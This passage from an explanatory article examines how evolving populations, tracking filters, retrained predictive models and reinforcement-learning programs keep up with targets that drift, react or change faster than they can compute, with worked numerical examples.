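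As the peak moves faster, the two thresholds get closer until they meet. If it moves every generation, G is at most about 0.11 at any mutation rate, so the population always loses the peak. The peak would have to be at least 7.8 high for the population to follow it. The required height rises to 10.4 for strings of 500 letters and 25.9 for a billion letters, because a longer string has more neighbours, so a mutant is less likely to be the right one. If the peak moves only every ten generations, a height of 1.7 is enough for 50 letters.

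Mutation rates can themselves evolve, but even with the best possible rate, a population would lose a peak of height 5 that moves every generation. For the population to keep the peak, some other feature would have to change, such as the peak's width. Jain and Krug report that a population can stay on a fixed peak at higher mutation rates if strings with a few wrong letters also replicate fast. At high mutation rates, a population can abandon a tall, narrow peak for a lower, broader one.

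The calculation also assumes an infinite population, in which every mutant exists in at least a tiny amount. When (h − 1)m is 50, the formula allows error rates as low as about 10^−22 per letter. At that rate, a population of a million would almost certainly contain no mutants when the peak moved, so a real population needs a much higher rate.

### The same thresholds in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a program that searches for a solution to a problem by mutating and selecting strings that encode possible solutions. Ronnewinkel, Wilke and Martinetz (1999), in *Genetic Algorithms in Time-Dependent Environments*, analyse a simple kind that does not mix the strings of two parents, and find the same two thresholds. In their runs, a million strings of 20 letters evolved under a peak of height 5 that moved every four generations. The population tracked the peak stably at a mutation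 rate of 2.2% per letter, but lost it after about 90 generations at 5.5%. The peak may later move back into the population by chance, but the population can't keep following it.

Ronnewinkel and colleagues chose a rate of 2.2% because it puts the most strings on the next peak just before each move. Nilsson and Snoad's method gives a best rate of 1/(nm), which is 1.25% here and falls towards zero as the moves become rarer. The true best rate can't fall towards zero, because a population needs mutants on the next peak however long the last one stood still. The error comes from letting the master's share of the population grow without limit, when it can't exceed 100%.

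Longer jumps are harder to follow. If the peak jumps to a string that differs in half the letters or more, a population gathered around the old peak is no better placed to find the new one than a random population. For shorter jumps, the best mutation rate depends on the distance, so no single rate is best for both one-letter and three-letter jumps.

### Fitting the average instead

Below the lower threshold, the population still responds to selection, but too slowly to follow the peak's individual moves. Ronnewinkel and colleagues explain that it then evolves as if on the time-averaged landscape. When a wandering peak is averaged over many moves, the landscape is flat, so there are no fitness differences for selection to act on.

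Wilke, Ronnewinkel and Martinetz, in *Dynamic Fitness Landscapes in Molecular Evolution*, show that this pattern is general. When a landscape changes periodically, the population tracks it if the changes are slow, but adapts to the average landscape if they are very fast. Whether a change is slow depends on the relaxation time, which is roughly how long the population takes to settle on a fixed landscape. If the average landscape is flat, sufficiently fast change leaves the population spread out over all strings at any mutation rate.

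The average is more useful if the peak stays in one place and only its height varies. Nilsson and Snoad, in *Quasispecies evolution on a fitness landscape with a fluctuating peak*, find that under fast variation the error threshold is the same as for a fixed peak of the average height. They estimate the population's response time as 1/(hQ − 1), which is a sixth of a generation for an average height h = 10 and Q = 0.7. With these values, small oscillations in height at a frequency of ω radians per generation make the master's share swing 6/√(36 + ω²) times as far as it would under very slow change, or 83% as far at ω = 4 and 10% at ω = 60. The population therefore acts as a low-pass filter, following slow changes and damping fast ones.

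Smoothing over fast changes can work better even for a system that could respond to them. Suppose a target switches between 0 and 1 every m steps, and the loss is the squared distance to it. A learner that averages a long record stays near 0.5, so its loss is about 0.25 per step. A learner that copies the latest observation is wrong by 1 on the first step after each switch, so its loss averages 1/m per step. Unless the copying learner has worked out the schedule, it does better only if the target stays put for more than four steps. If the observations also carry noise with a variance of 0.1, its average loss rises to 1/m + 0.1, and the target must stay put for at least seven steps for copying to do better.

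This works because 0.5 is a tolerable compromise. If 0 and 1 were two locks, a key cut halfway between them would open neither, so the learner would do better to carry one key and be right half the time. Even that fails for the wandering peak, because any one string is at the peak only a tiny fraction of the time.

### A moving optimum and a shrinking population

Populations can also die out while they still have a strong signal. Quantitative genetics studies traits such as body size, which vary continuously and depend on many genes. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, review models in which the environment favours one value of a trait, the optimum, and this value moves. In the basic model, developed by Lynch and Lande and later by Bürger and Lynch, the optimum moves a distance v each generation, and an individual's fitness declines along a bell curve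 as its trait value gets further from the optimum.

The population's average trait closes a fraction V_G/V_S of the gap in each generation. V_G is the part of the trait's variance that offspring inherit, and V_S measures the width of the bell curve. The average therefore trails the optimum by a steady distance, which *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives as

lag = vV_S/V_G

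This is the simple tracker's v/η, with V_G/V_S as the step size. The pull grows with distance, so the population never loses the signal. But a population that trails further behind has fewer surviving offspring. If it would grow at a rate b with its average at the optimum, a lag of L reduces the growth rate to b − L²/(2V_S). Growth stops when the optimum moves at

critical v = V_G √(2b/V_S)

Suppose V_G = 0.4, V_S = 20 and b = 0.1, with the trait measured in standard deviations:

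| Speed of the optimum per generation | Lag | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | −0.056 |

The lag grows smoothly throughout, but at speeds above 0.04 the population shrinks every generation until it dies out. The critical lag, at which a population just replaces itself, is 2 in this example. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* compares the actual lag of wild animal populations with their critical lag.

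According to Kopp and Matuszewski, a population usually dies out because every individual, including the best adapted, is too far from the optimum, not because it lacks genetic variation. Variation does run short in the last stages, when the small population loses it by chance. This lowers V_G, which increases the lag and speeds up the collapse. They also explain that moderately strong selection allows the fastest change because weak selection lets the population fall far behind, while very strong selection removes many individuals even when the average trait is at the optimum.

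Bürger and Lynch thought that populations could typically sustain a change of about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, though perhaps as little as 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put the limit at 2–4% or less. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with heritability, mutation and trait variance drawn from ranges found in nature. Only 5.1% kept up with their moving optimum for all 240,000 generations. That share depends on the speeds tested, and the fastest optima moved by at least a whole standard deviation per generation, so the speed that the survivors sustained is more informative. The median was about 3%, or 1.9% after correcting for the survivors' unusually high supply of new mutations.

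Half of the simulated populations died out within 141 generations. This overstates how long populations would last, because the simulation restored every surviving population to full size each generation. Pagel and colleagues also warn that a population can change steadily and seem to be keeping up while its lag grows towards the point of collapse.

### Evolutionary rescue

Evolutionary rescue is the survival, through adaptation, of a population that would otherwise have died out. Typically, a sudden change leaves most members poorly adapted, so the population shrinks, then recovers as better-adapted members take over. Yeast, for example, has evolved in the laboratory to tolerate salt concentrations that used to kill it. The population must adapt before it dies out, which Kopp and Matuszewski say it can do only if it starts out large and the change is not too great.

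The same example shows how much both conditions matter. If the optimum jumps by 4 standard deviations and then stays there, the growth rate drops from 0.1 to −0.3. The population closes 2% of the remaining gap per generation, so it takes about 35 generations to get within the critical lag of 2. By then only 1.6% of the population remains. A population of 10,000 would fall to about 160 and recover, but one of 50 would die out. After a jump of 6, fewer than one in a million individuals would remain. These figures are optimistic because they assume the shrinking population keeps all its genetic variation.

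Under steady drift, a population that shrinks at its steady lag cannot recover while the optimum keeps moving at that speed, so it survives only if its growth rate stays positive throughout.

### What carries over to learning programs

The critical rate in the moving-optimum model comes from death, which has no direct counterpart in a single learning program. At a speed of 0.05, the population in the example dies out, but a program with the same step size would trail the target by 2.5 indefinitely and could catch up if the target stopped. A program has a critical rate if its errors use up something it needs to keep running. For example, a trading program that loses money whenever it is out of date will go bankrupt if it trails too far behind, however good its signal.

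The problem of a vanishing signal applies more directly to AI agents. Suppose an agent rewrites its own tools and keeps a rewrite if it passes more tests. If the tasks change so much that every version fails every test, all rewrites score the same and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. Partial credit for nearly correct solutions would give it a signal farther from a full solution, so it could follow a faster change.

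The assumption of local mutation also applies to genetic algorithms and to programs that make small random edits to themselves. It describes gradient descent poorly, because gradient descent calculates a direction instead of relying on random mutations. An agent that uses a language model to propose rewrites can change many parts at once in a coordinated way, so it may have a better chance of making a long jump to the target than a population of mutating strings. How much this helps depends on whether the language model has any information about where the new target is.

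In the quasispecies model, the mutation rate determines both how widely the population searches and how much its best string, the master, is damaged. A program can also save an intact copy of itself and experiment on another. Jain and Krug describe a biological version, in which an error-free enzyme makes some of the copies. If the enzyme makes more than 1/h of the copies, where h is the height of the peak (a fifth for a peak of height 5), the master survives at any error rate in the other copies. This removes the upper limit on mutation for a fixed peak, but it does not help a population follow a faster-moving peak, because an exact copy of the old master is never on the new peak.

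The infinite-population assumption is the least realistic one for programs. An agent that tests a few dozen versions of itself between changes in its task will miss most of the possible small edits, so it can lose a target that it could follow according to the infinite-population formula. Testing more versions helps, but each test takes time, and the target may move meanwhile.

Many animals can individually adjust to their environment faster than their species evolves, an ability called phenotypic plasticity. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation to Climate* describes an extended moving-optimum model for birds that adjust their laying date to the temperature. If plasticity covers half of the optimum's movement without reducing fitness, evolution has to follow only the other half, and the critical speed in the example doubles to 0.08. A program that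 learns within each task and rewrites itself between tasks could benefit in the same way. But according to Kopp and Matuszewski, strong plasticity raises the risk of extinction when environmental cues are unreliable, because individuals then adjust to conditions that never arrive.

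## Predictable, random and reactive change

How closely a learner can follow a target depends on how the target moves as well as how fast. A target that moves 0.1 per step may be travelling in a straight line, wandering at random, or moving only because the learner moved. A learner with the right design can follow the straight line almost perfectly, but no design removes the error for a random walk. If the target reacts to the learner, learning faster can widen the gap.

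### Estimating the target's velocity

The simple tracker lags behind a steadily moving target because it corrects its position without ever learning that the target is moving. Suppose it also keeps an estimate w of how far the target moves per step. At each step it now does four things:

1. It predicts the target's position by adding w to its last position estimate.
2. It observes the target and calculates the gap r between the observation and the prediction.
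3. It sets its new position estimate to the prediction plus ηr.
4. It adds βr to w.

The number β is the gain of the velocity estimate. Engineers call this rule an alpha-beta filter and have long used it to track aircraft on radar.

A steady nonzero gap would make the fourth step change w by the same amount every time, so the predictions would keep speeding up or slowing down. The gap to a target of constant speed would then change, which means only a gap of zero can last. With v = 0.1, η = 0.2 and β = 0.02, a tracker that starts on target with w = 0 falls at most 0.33 behind, at the seventh time step, and then catches up. From the thirtieth time step on, the gap stays below 0.01. Without the velocity estimate, the gap would settle at 0.5.

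If the target accelerates, so that its speed rises by a at every step, w must also rise by a at every step to match it. Since w rises by βr, the gap settles where βr = a, which gives

lag = a/β

For a = 0.002 and β = 0.02, the lag a/β is 0.1. The simple tracker's lag, v/η, would grow without limit because v keeps growing. Adding a third estimate, for the acceleration, would remove the a/β lag as well, leaving a lag only when the target's acceleration changes.

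The velocity estimate makes the tracker more sensitive to noise. If the observations have an error variance of 1 and the target stands still, the mean squared error of the predictions is 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the simple tracker with the same η. When the target moves at 0.1 per step, the error is still 0.17, while the simple tracker's rises to 0.36, and no step size brings it below 0.29.

If the target's speed never changes, the error can go to zero. A straight line has two parameters, a starting point and a speed, and these stay the same however far the target travels. A learner that fits a line to all n past observations predicts the next position with a mean squared error of about 4σ²/n, or 0.04 after 100 observations when σ = 1. By then, the learner that averages all its observations is 4.95 behind the target. When a target moves by a fixed law, a learner can estimate that law,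 so convergence is again the right goal. Khodadadian's lower bound is consistent with this because it concerns the worst target within a drift budget, which turns in directions the learner can't detect in time.

The velocity estimate does harm when the target turns. If the target stops, the tracker using the estimate overshoots by up to 0.33. If the target reverses, that tracker ends up as much as 0.66 away, whereas the simple tracker is never more than 0.5 away. The velocity estimate helps overall only if the target usually holds its course long enough to make up for the overshoot.

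### Drift with a known structure

A target can also change in structured ways other than moving in a straight line. In *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni study a learner that sees random examples labelled by a changing rule and has to estimate the whole sequence of rules. They consider several restrictions on the changes, which may be arbitrary but rare, or small on average. In another case, the rules form a graph, and the target moves slowly through it, changing only from one rule to a neighbouring one.

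Such restrictions help because they leave fewer possible histories to choose among. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules and the learner sees 100 examples with yes-or-no labels. If the rule can change to any other at every step, there are 1,000^100 histories, and identifying one takes almost 1,000 bits of information, but the labels supply at most 100. If the rule changes at most once, there are about 100 million histories, and identifying one takes 27 bits. If it changes at most once and only to one of two neighbours, 18 bits are enough. No learner can solve the first problem with 100 examples, but the other two may be solvable.

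The cube-root floor for classifiers, (dΔ)^(1/3), applies when the learner knows only that the drift per step is at most Δ. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, note that Freund and Mansour improved on it for drift at a constant rate. A simple example shows how. Suppose the share of spam in someone's email rises by 0.0001 with every message. The share among the latest 1,000 messages trails the current share by 0.05, and the share among the 1,000 before those trails it by 0.15. Multiplying the newer figure by 1.5 and subtracting half the older one cancels the lag exactly. This increases the random error by a factor of about 1.6, but only to about 0.02.

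Mohri and Muñoz Medina also question the usual measure of drift, which counts every change in the distribution of the data. Their measure, the discrepancy, counts a change only to the extent that it alters the loss of some classifier the learner might choose. If emails get longer but none of the candidate spam filters uses length, the distribution may change a lot while the discrepancy stays at zero. Their algorithm uses the discrepancy to combine the classifiers that a learner has produced at different times, choosing the weights that give the best guarantee for the current data. The learner can then rely more on older data that resembles the current data than on newer data that doesn't, though they tested the algorithm only in preliminary experiments.

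### Random walks

A velocity estimate doesn't help if the target moves by a random walk, in which each step is independent of earlier ones and averages zero. Past steps contain no information about the next, so the best prediction is that the target will stay where it is. A learner that sees the target exactly and predicts this has a mean squared error of s², the variance of the steps. If it adds a velocity estimate with gain β, the error rises to 2s²/(2 − β). With β = 1, the learner expects the target to repeat its last step, and its mean squared error doubles. With β = 0.2, the error is 11% higher than with no velocity estimate.

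When a random walk is observed with noise, and its steps and the noise both follow a bell curve, no estimator has a smaller long-run error than a simple tracker whose step size satisfies η²/(1 − η) = s²/σ². For s = 0.1 and σ = 1, the step size is about 0.095 and the mean squared error is 0.105. If the target instead moves in a straight line at the same speed, the simple tracker's best error is 0.29, but a better design can reduce that almost to zero.

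Many real targets are only partly predictable. If each step has a correlation of ρ with the one before, a learner that sees the target exactly can reduce its squared error from s² to (1 − ρ²)s². A correlation of 0.9 cuts the typical error by more than half, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 13%. Weak regularities are also hard to tell from chance. After 100 steps, a random walk is typically about ten step lengths from where it started, and a learner searching for a slow trend can mistake this for one.

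### Predictions that change what they predict

The targets discussed so far move in the same way whatever the learner does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data once people use them. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of a traffic jam can make the jam less likely, because drivers take another road. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, but using the retrained model changes the data again.

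In the simplest case, the model's output is a single number x, its prediction of some outcome, and the outcome that follows has a mean of

a + εx

Here a is the part that doesn't depend on the prediction, and ε is the strength of the reaction. Retraining to minimise the squared error replaces x with the mean of the latest outcomes, so

new x = a + εx

The prediction stops changing when x = a + εx, which gives x = a/(1 − ε). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to this point by ε, so retraining converges if ε is between −1 and 1.

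With a = 1 and ε = 0.5, a model that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1.2, it goes to 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without limit. The formula still gives a fixed point, at −5, but retraining moves the model away from it. In both cases, the model reaches the current target in each round, and the target then moves. It moves half as far as the model just did when ε = 0.5, and 20% farther when ε = 1.2.

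Learning more slowly can help when the reaction is negative. With ε = −1.2, full retraining takes the model from 0 to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, swinging ever wider around the fixed point at 0.45. If the model moves only halfway to the latest mean each time, it goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and is then almost at the fixed point. With ε = 1.2, smaller steps only slow the divergence, because the target still moves farther than the model.

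Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models with many parameters. In their version, ε is the maximum shift in the data distribution per unit change in the parameters. As before, μ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and L is the maximum change in its slope per unit change in the parameters or the data. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is below μ/L. For the squared error in the example, μ and L are equal, so the limit is 1. If ε reaches μ/L, or if the loss lacks a positive μ or a finite L, in some cases retraining never settles. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents convergence below μ/L as the basic guarantee.

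An abrupt reaction can rule out a stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least a half and 1 when it is lower, so every prediction is wrong. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting a half would give only a quarter of the squared error.

They also simulated a lender that scores loan applicants. The simulation used real records of about 18,000 people and let applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like better risks. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but failed to settle when they could change a lot. A second method, which took one gradient step per round, also settled when reactions were weak, although none of the reaction strengths tested met its theoretical condition. The theorems'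 conditions are therefore stricter than necessary in this case. Because the simulation used a formula for applicants' reactions, it does not show how real applicants would react.

### Stable but not best

At a stable point, the model is the best one for the data it produces, so it has no lag. But another model might do better on the different data it would produce. In the linear example this can't happen, because predictions shift only the mean of the outcome. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) likewise finds that retraining reaches the optimum in a simple regression problem where only the mean shifts. When the model also affects the spread of the data, retraining doesn't reach the optimum, and with limited samples it may not converge.

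A coin shows the difference, in a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose it comes up heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and 2 percentage points more often for every 10 points that the forecast rises. Retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right and has a mean squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% is too high, since the coin then comes up heads only about 77% of the time. But its error is lower, at 0.1833, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

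*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can even converge to the worst available forecast. This happens in a class of problems where the outcome's reaction to the forecast is between 50% and 100% as strong as the reaction at which retraining stops converging. For example, suppose a coin is fair when the forecast is 50% heads, and its chance of heads moves 6 points for every 10 points the forecast moves. Starting from a forecast of 70%, retraining moves the forecast to 62%, then 57%, and eventually converges to 50%, where the squared error is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error. If the forecaster announces heads with certainty, the coin comes up heads 80% of the time and the error is 0.20.

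So a low error does not show that a model has learned about the world as it was before. The model may have made the world easier to predict, which improves its score but does not necessarily benefit the people it makes predictions about.

### Estimating the reaction

A learner can estimate how its target reacts, much as it can estimate a velocity. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to do this in the linear case. With ε = 1.2, three successive predictions might be 1, 2.2 and 3.64. They change by 1.2 and then 1.44, and the ratio of these changes is ε. Subtracting 1.2 × 1 from 2.2 gives a = 1. The learner can then calculate the stable point, −5, which retraining would never reach.

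The method needs exact averages and an environment that otherwise stays the same. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a rises by 0.1 per round, from 1 to 1.1 to 1.2. Retraining from 0 then gives 1, 1.6 and 2.0. The ratio of the changes is 0.67 rather than 0.5, so the learner overestimates the reaction and puts the stable point at 2.8 instead of 2.4. Hardt confirms that the ratio no longer identifies the reaction once the environment varies with time, unless the learner knows more about how it varies.

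Hardt's other remedy is a penalty on large predictions, which divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if ε is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2, a penalty of δ = 0.5 is enough for convergence, and the prediction settles at 1/(1.5 − 1.2), or 3.33. However, the outcomes then average 5, so the prediction remains permanently too low.

Hardt gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. If the reaction is equally strong for all videos, the bias doesn't change their ranking, because it multiplies every prediction by the same factor. A video with a = 2 gets twice the prediction of one with a = 1. But if ε is only 0.5 for the better video, its prediction settles at 2, below the other's 3.33, and the worse video ranks higher.

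### Targets that drift and react

Cutler and colleagues combine the two kinds of movement by letting the data depend on both the time and the learner's current setting. Each moment then has its own equilibrium, the setting that would be stable if the data stopped changing with time, and the learner tries to track it. The learner can only sample data produced by its current setting, not by the equilibrium setting, so its slope estimates are biased. As the learner gets closer to the equilibrium, the bias shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, and Cutler and colleagues show that all their tracking guarantees carry over with essentially no loss of efficiency.

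That statement concerns how the error scales, and the reaction can still make a large difference to its size. In the linear example, let a rise by v per step while the learner closes a fraction η of the gap between its prediction and the current mean outcome. The equilibrium a/(1 − ε) moves at v/(1 − ε), and the learner closes only a fraction η(1 − ε) of its distance to it at each step, so

lag = v/(η(1 − ε)²)

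With v = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the lag is 0.5 without a reaction and 2 with ε = 0.5. With ε = −0.5, the lag is 0.22, because a self-defeating reaction makes the equilibrium move more slowly and strengthens the correction.

Hardt shows that if the environment varies in a repeating cycle, such as the seasons, a model with a weak enough reaction settles into its own cycle, whatever its starting point. If the variation is arbitrary, the model may have no single stable point to settle on, but the influence of its starting point still fades.

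### Retraining on willing users

Retraining can go wrong even when nobody is trying to defeat the system. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a stylised model in which users and an AI system have the same goal. The users adapt their behaviour to the system, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the developer retrains greedily, using whatever data come in without deliberately exploring.

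In the model, this can fail in two ways. In every version, there is a positive probability that the system gets stuck with a suboptimal outcome because it explores too little. For example, if an assistant is bad at drafting contracts, users may stop asking it for them, so it never gets the data it would need to improve. In some versions, the system can also end up strictly worse than it began. A positive probability can be very small, so the result doesn't show how often real systems get stuck, only that shared goals don't guarantee they won't.

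More frequent retraining would not help the assistant with contracts, because the data it lacks never arrive. *NOVA* (2026), which models how AI systems discover new knowledge, finds a similar problem in systems that retrain on results they have already accepted. Possibilities that had some chance of coming up at the start can drop out before the system finds them. Mixing in a fixed base distribution at every round prevents this, because every possibility in that distribution keeps some chance of coming up.

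### Rivals that adapt in return

Rivals have a reason to make the learner's evidence obsolete. Perdomo and colleagues mention fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to whatever system is in place. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls a policy self-undermining if the small change that most improves its performance on past data makes it perform worse in use. This happens when a policy exploits patterns in others' current behavior. The more it gains from those patterns, the more the others gain by changing their strategies or leaving.

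In terms of the simple tracker, suppose a rival responds to the learner's pace, so that the target's speed is proportional to the step size, v = cη. Then

lag = v/η = cη/η = c

The lag is the same however fast the learner becomes. With c = 0.5, the target moves 0.1 per step at a step size of 0.2 and 0.2 per step at a step size of 0.4, and the lag is 0.5 in both cases. Noise makes the faster learner less accurate. If the observations have an error variance of 1, the total squared error is 0.26 at a step size of 0.02, 0.36 at 0.2 and 0.50 at 0.4, so the best response to such a rival is to revise slowly.

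This model fits a rival that responds promptly to each revision and has no other reason to change. Suppose spammers can test their messages against a filter and rewrite them after every update. If the filter's owner switches from weekly to daily updates, the spammers rewrite daily too, and the filter remains one rewrite behind.

It doesn't fit if the rival can't keep up. If the target in the example can't move more than 0.1 per step, a learner with a step size of 0.5 cuts its lag to 0.2. It also doesn't fit when the target moves independently of the learner as well as reacting to it. With an independent drift of 0.1 per step added to the reaction, the lag is 0.1/η + 0.5. Raising the step size from 0.2 to 1 reduces the first term from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the second unchanged.

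Whether the learner catches up also depends on how strongly the target reacts. Suppose the target retreats by k times each move the learner makes towards it. This is the earlier case of a + εx, with k in place of ε. If k is below 1, the learner gains a little ground at every step and eventually catches up. If k is above 1, it falls farther behind. If k is exactly 1, the gap stays at its starting value and the target's speed is η times the gap, so the constant-lag model is the boundary between these two cases.

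A rival that retreats in a straight line at a constant speed is also predictable, and a tracker that estimates velocity would catch it. The rival would then do better to move unpredictably, so both sides' designs matter as well as their speeds. In some contests the learner doesn't need to track its rival at all. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who always copies the opponent's last choice loses to anyone who notices the pattern. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average against any opponent, however fast, but gives up the chance to exploit a predictable one.

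### Slowing the environment down

A learner can also reduce its lag by acting on the environment. When organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection pressures they face, biologists call it niche construction. For example, ants that reinforce a trail by using it make the route to food more permanent.

Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2023), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, model an environment that favours one of two options, such as looking for food on the left or the right, and switches between them at random. The agent keeps a running average of noisy samples, so a longer memory reduces noise but increases lag. Under the trade-off they set out, the best memory length grows roughly with the square root of the average time between switches, so an environment that is four times as stable calls for a memory only about twice as long.

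Some of their agents can change how often the environment switches. In one setting, the environment has a 20% chance of switching at each step if the agent leaves it alone. A "stabiliser" whose estimate matches the environment perfectly reduces that chance to 1%, but its influence weakens as its estimate gets worse. Just after a switch, when a previously accurate estimate points the wrong way, the chance rises to about 19%. An agent must therefore track its environment well before it can stabilise it, and it loses most of its control after an unexpected switch.

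According to Lee and colleagues, stabilising evolves when neural tissue uses a lot of resources, the environment changes quickly and the agent benefits from representing many different states of it. The agent then needs less memory because the environment stores the information. They also model "destabilisers", which make the environment switch more often when they match it. An accurate destabiliser raises the chance of a switch from 20% to 39%. This makes its own task harder, but it can still benefit if competitors are hurt more, as when a guerrilla force chooses at random which battles to give up.

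The operators of an AI agent can similarly stabilise its environment by fixing the versions of the software it depends on, so that its tools change only when the operators choose. This helps a noisy learner much only if it slows the target a great deal, because halving the distance to the lowest point of a drifting function takes an eightfold slowdown. It also works only for the parts of the environment that the operators control, and the owner of a fraud detector can't stop fraudsters from changing their methods.

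Stabilising carries a further risk. Lee and colleagues find that long memory is particularly valuable to stabilisers in slow environments. But an agent that relies on a long memory will adjust slowly if it can no longer stabilise its environment and the old rate of change returns.

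## Limits set by computing time and by the size of the agent

A learner can fall behind even if it receives immediate, accurate information about every change. Suppose a navigation program gets an exact report as soon as a road closes or reopens. It still has to compute the best routes for the new map, and the map may change again before it finishes.

Suppose a program takes ten minutes to calculate a set of routes, and starts each calculation from the latest map as soon as the last one ends. Each set of routes is based on a map that is already ten minutes old when the routes are ready, and drivers then use those routes for another ten minutes. The routes are therefore always ten to twenty minutes out of date. If one road changes per minute, they miss ten to twenty changes. A computer twice as fast would halve these figures.

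In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove that in the worst case the program can't save time by correcting its old routes instead of starting again, even when only one road has closed.

### What one small change costs

They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A problem has S states, A actions and H steps. Each action brings a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a next state, which may depend on chance. The value function V_h(s) is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect on average from state s at step h onwards. A program can calculate it backwards from the last step:

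V_h(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of [reward for a + average of V_(h+1) over the states that a can lead to]

For example, suppose a traveller chooses among four buses, each of which stops at one of two towns with equal probability. The traveller gets a reward of 1 in some towns and nothing in the others. At first only town P gives a reward. Then town Q does too, and later only Q does.

| Bus | Towns | Value at first | After Q starts paying | After P stops paying |
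|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P or Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Q or R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | R or S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | P or S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best choice | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each change happens in one town but alters the values of two buses. If there were a million buses and half of them served Q, a change in Q would alter half a million values, and any of those buses might now be the best.

Papadimitriou and Peng allow only the smallest possible change: for one action in one state, some probability moves from one next state to another. The program is told exactly what changed and has to keep only the value of the starting state up to date, just precisely enough to tell a best total of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. Even so, over a worst-case sequence of changes, each change takes almost S × A × H operations on average. That is about the number of entries in the whole table of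 states, actions and steps, so updating the value saves little over recomputing it from scratch.

The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is widely accepted but unproven. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to determine whether any setting of n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist if each clause of the formula contains at most k variables, but under the hypothesis their advantage vanishes as k grows. The better-known assumption that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it separates problems with reasonably fast solutions from those without, and recomputing a value function already counts as reasonably fast.

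A matching problem connects the formulas to the buses. There are n buses, each with a list of the towns it serves, and n lists of towns that might pay. The problem is to decide whether some bus serves every town on one of the paying lists, or whether the bus lists and paying lists all overlap only slightly. If the hypothesis holds, this takes about n² steps, roughly one for each pair of lists. The navigation program can solve the problem by taking the paying lists one at a time. There are few towns, so each new list requires only a few changes, and the value of the starting state then shows whether any bus matches it. If the program could process each change in far fewer than n steps, it would get through all n lists in far fewer than n² steps, which the hypothesis rules out.

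A perfect match must also raise the value noticeably. If a bus serves ten towns and only two offer a reward, the traveller succeeds 20% of the time. Papadimitriou and Peng therefore let a traveller who lands in the wrong town try again. Five tries raise the chance of success to 67%, while slight overlaps still yield little.

A problem with a million states, a hundred actions and ten steps has a billion table entries. At a billion operations per second, starting again takes about a second. Each yes-or-no fact the program adds to its description of the world doubles the number of states, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more fact in the same time. Adding twenty facts, such as whether each of twenty bridges is open, would raise the time from one second to about twelve days.

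This worst-case result doesn't show how often real problems are this hard, and Papadimitriou and Peng say that such results are never conclusive in deep learning. Their proof also doesn't cover programs that approximate the value function, for example with a neural network, instead of storing it in a table, though they conjecture that a similar result holds. In practice, they suggest exploring further after each change and restarting from scratch once further exploration stops helping much.

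### Why new actions are easier to absorb

Adding an action causes much less difficulty than altering one. A new bus can't worsen the traveller's prospects, because the traveller can ignore it. If buses are only added, the values never fall, and since no value can exceed H, their total rise is limited.

Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm exploits this by skipping small updates. To keep the starting value accurate to within ε, it rewrites a stored value only when the true value has risen by more than ε/(4H). Since each value can rise by at most H in total, it needs at most 4H²/ε rewrites, however many actions arrive. With H = 10 and ε = 1, the algorithm ignores rises of up to 0.025 and rewrites each value at most 400 times. It also replaces the exact probabilities for each action with a limited sample of next states, so few rewrites affect any one action.

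The average computing time per new action is then of order H⁵/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. With the same numbers, H⁵/ε³ is 100,000. In a table of a billion entries, the logarithmic factors can cancel the whole saving in time. But computing time hardly grows with the number of states, so the saving is very large in much larger tables.

This limit on rewrites doesn't hold when existing actions change. If town Q keeps switching between paying and not paying, the same half-million values can rise and fall with every switch. The argument doesn't cover removing actions either, because that can also lower values. By the same logic, an AI agent should find it easier to adapt to a new tool than to a change in how an old one behaves.

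The saving also depends on tolerating some error. If the program has to keep the value accurate to within about 1/T over T additions, then in some sequences each addition takes almost T operations.

### Worlds too big to store

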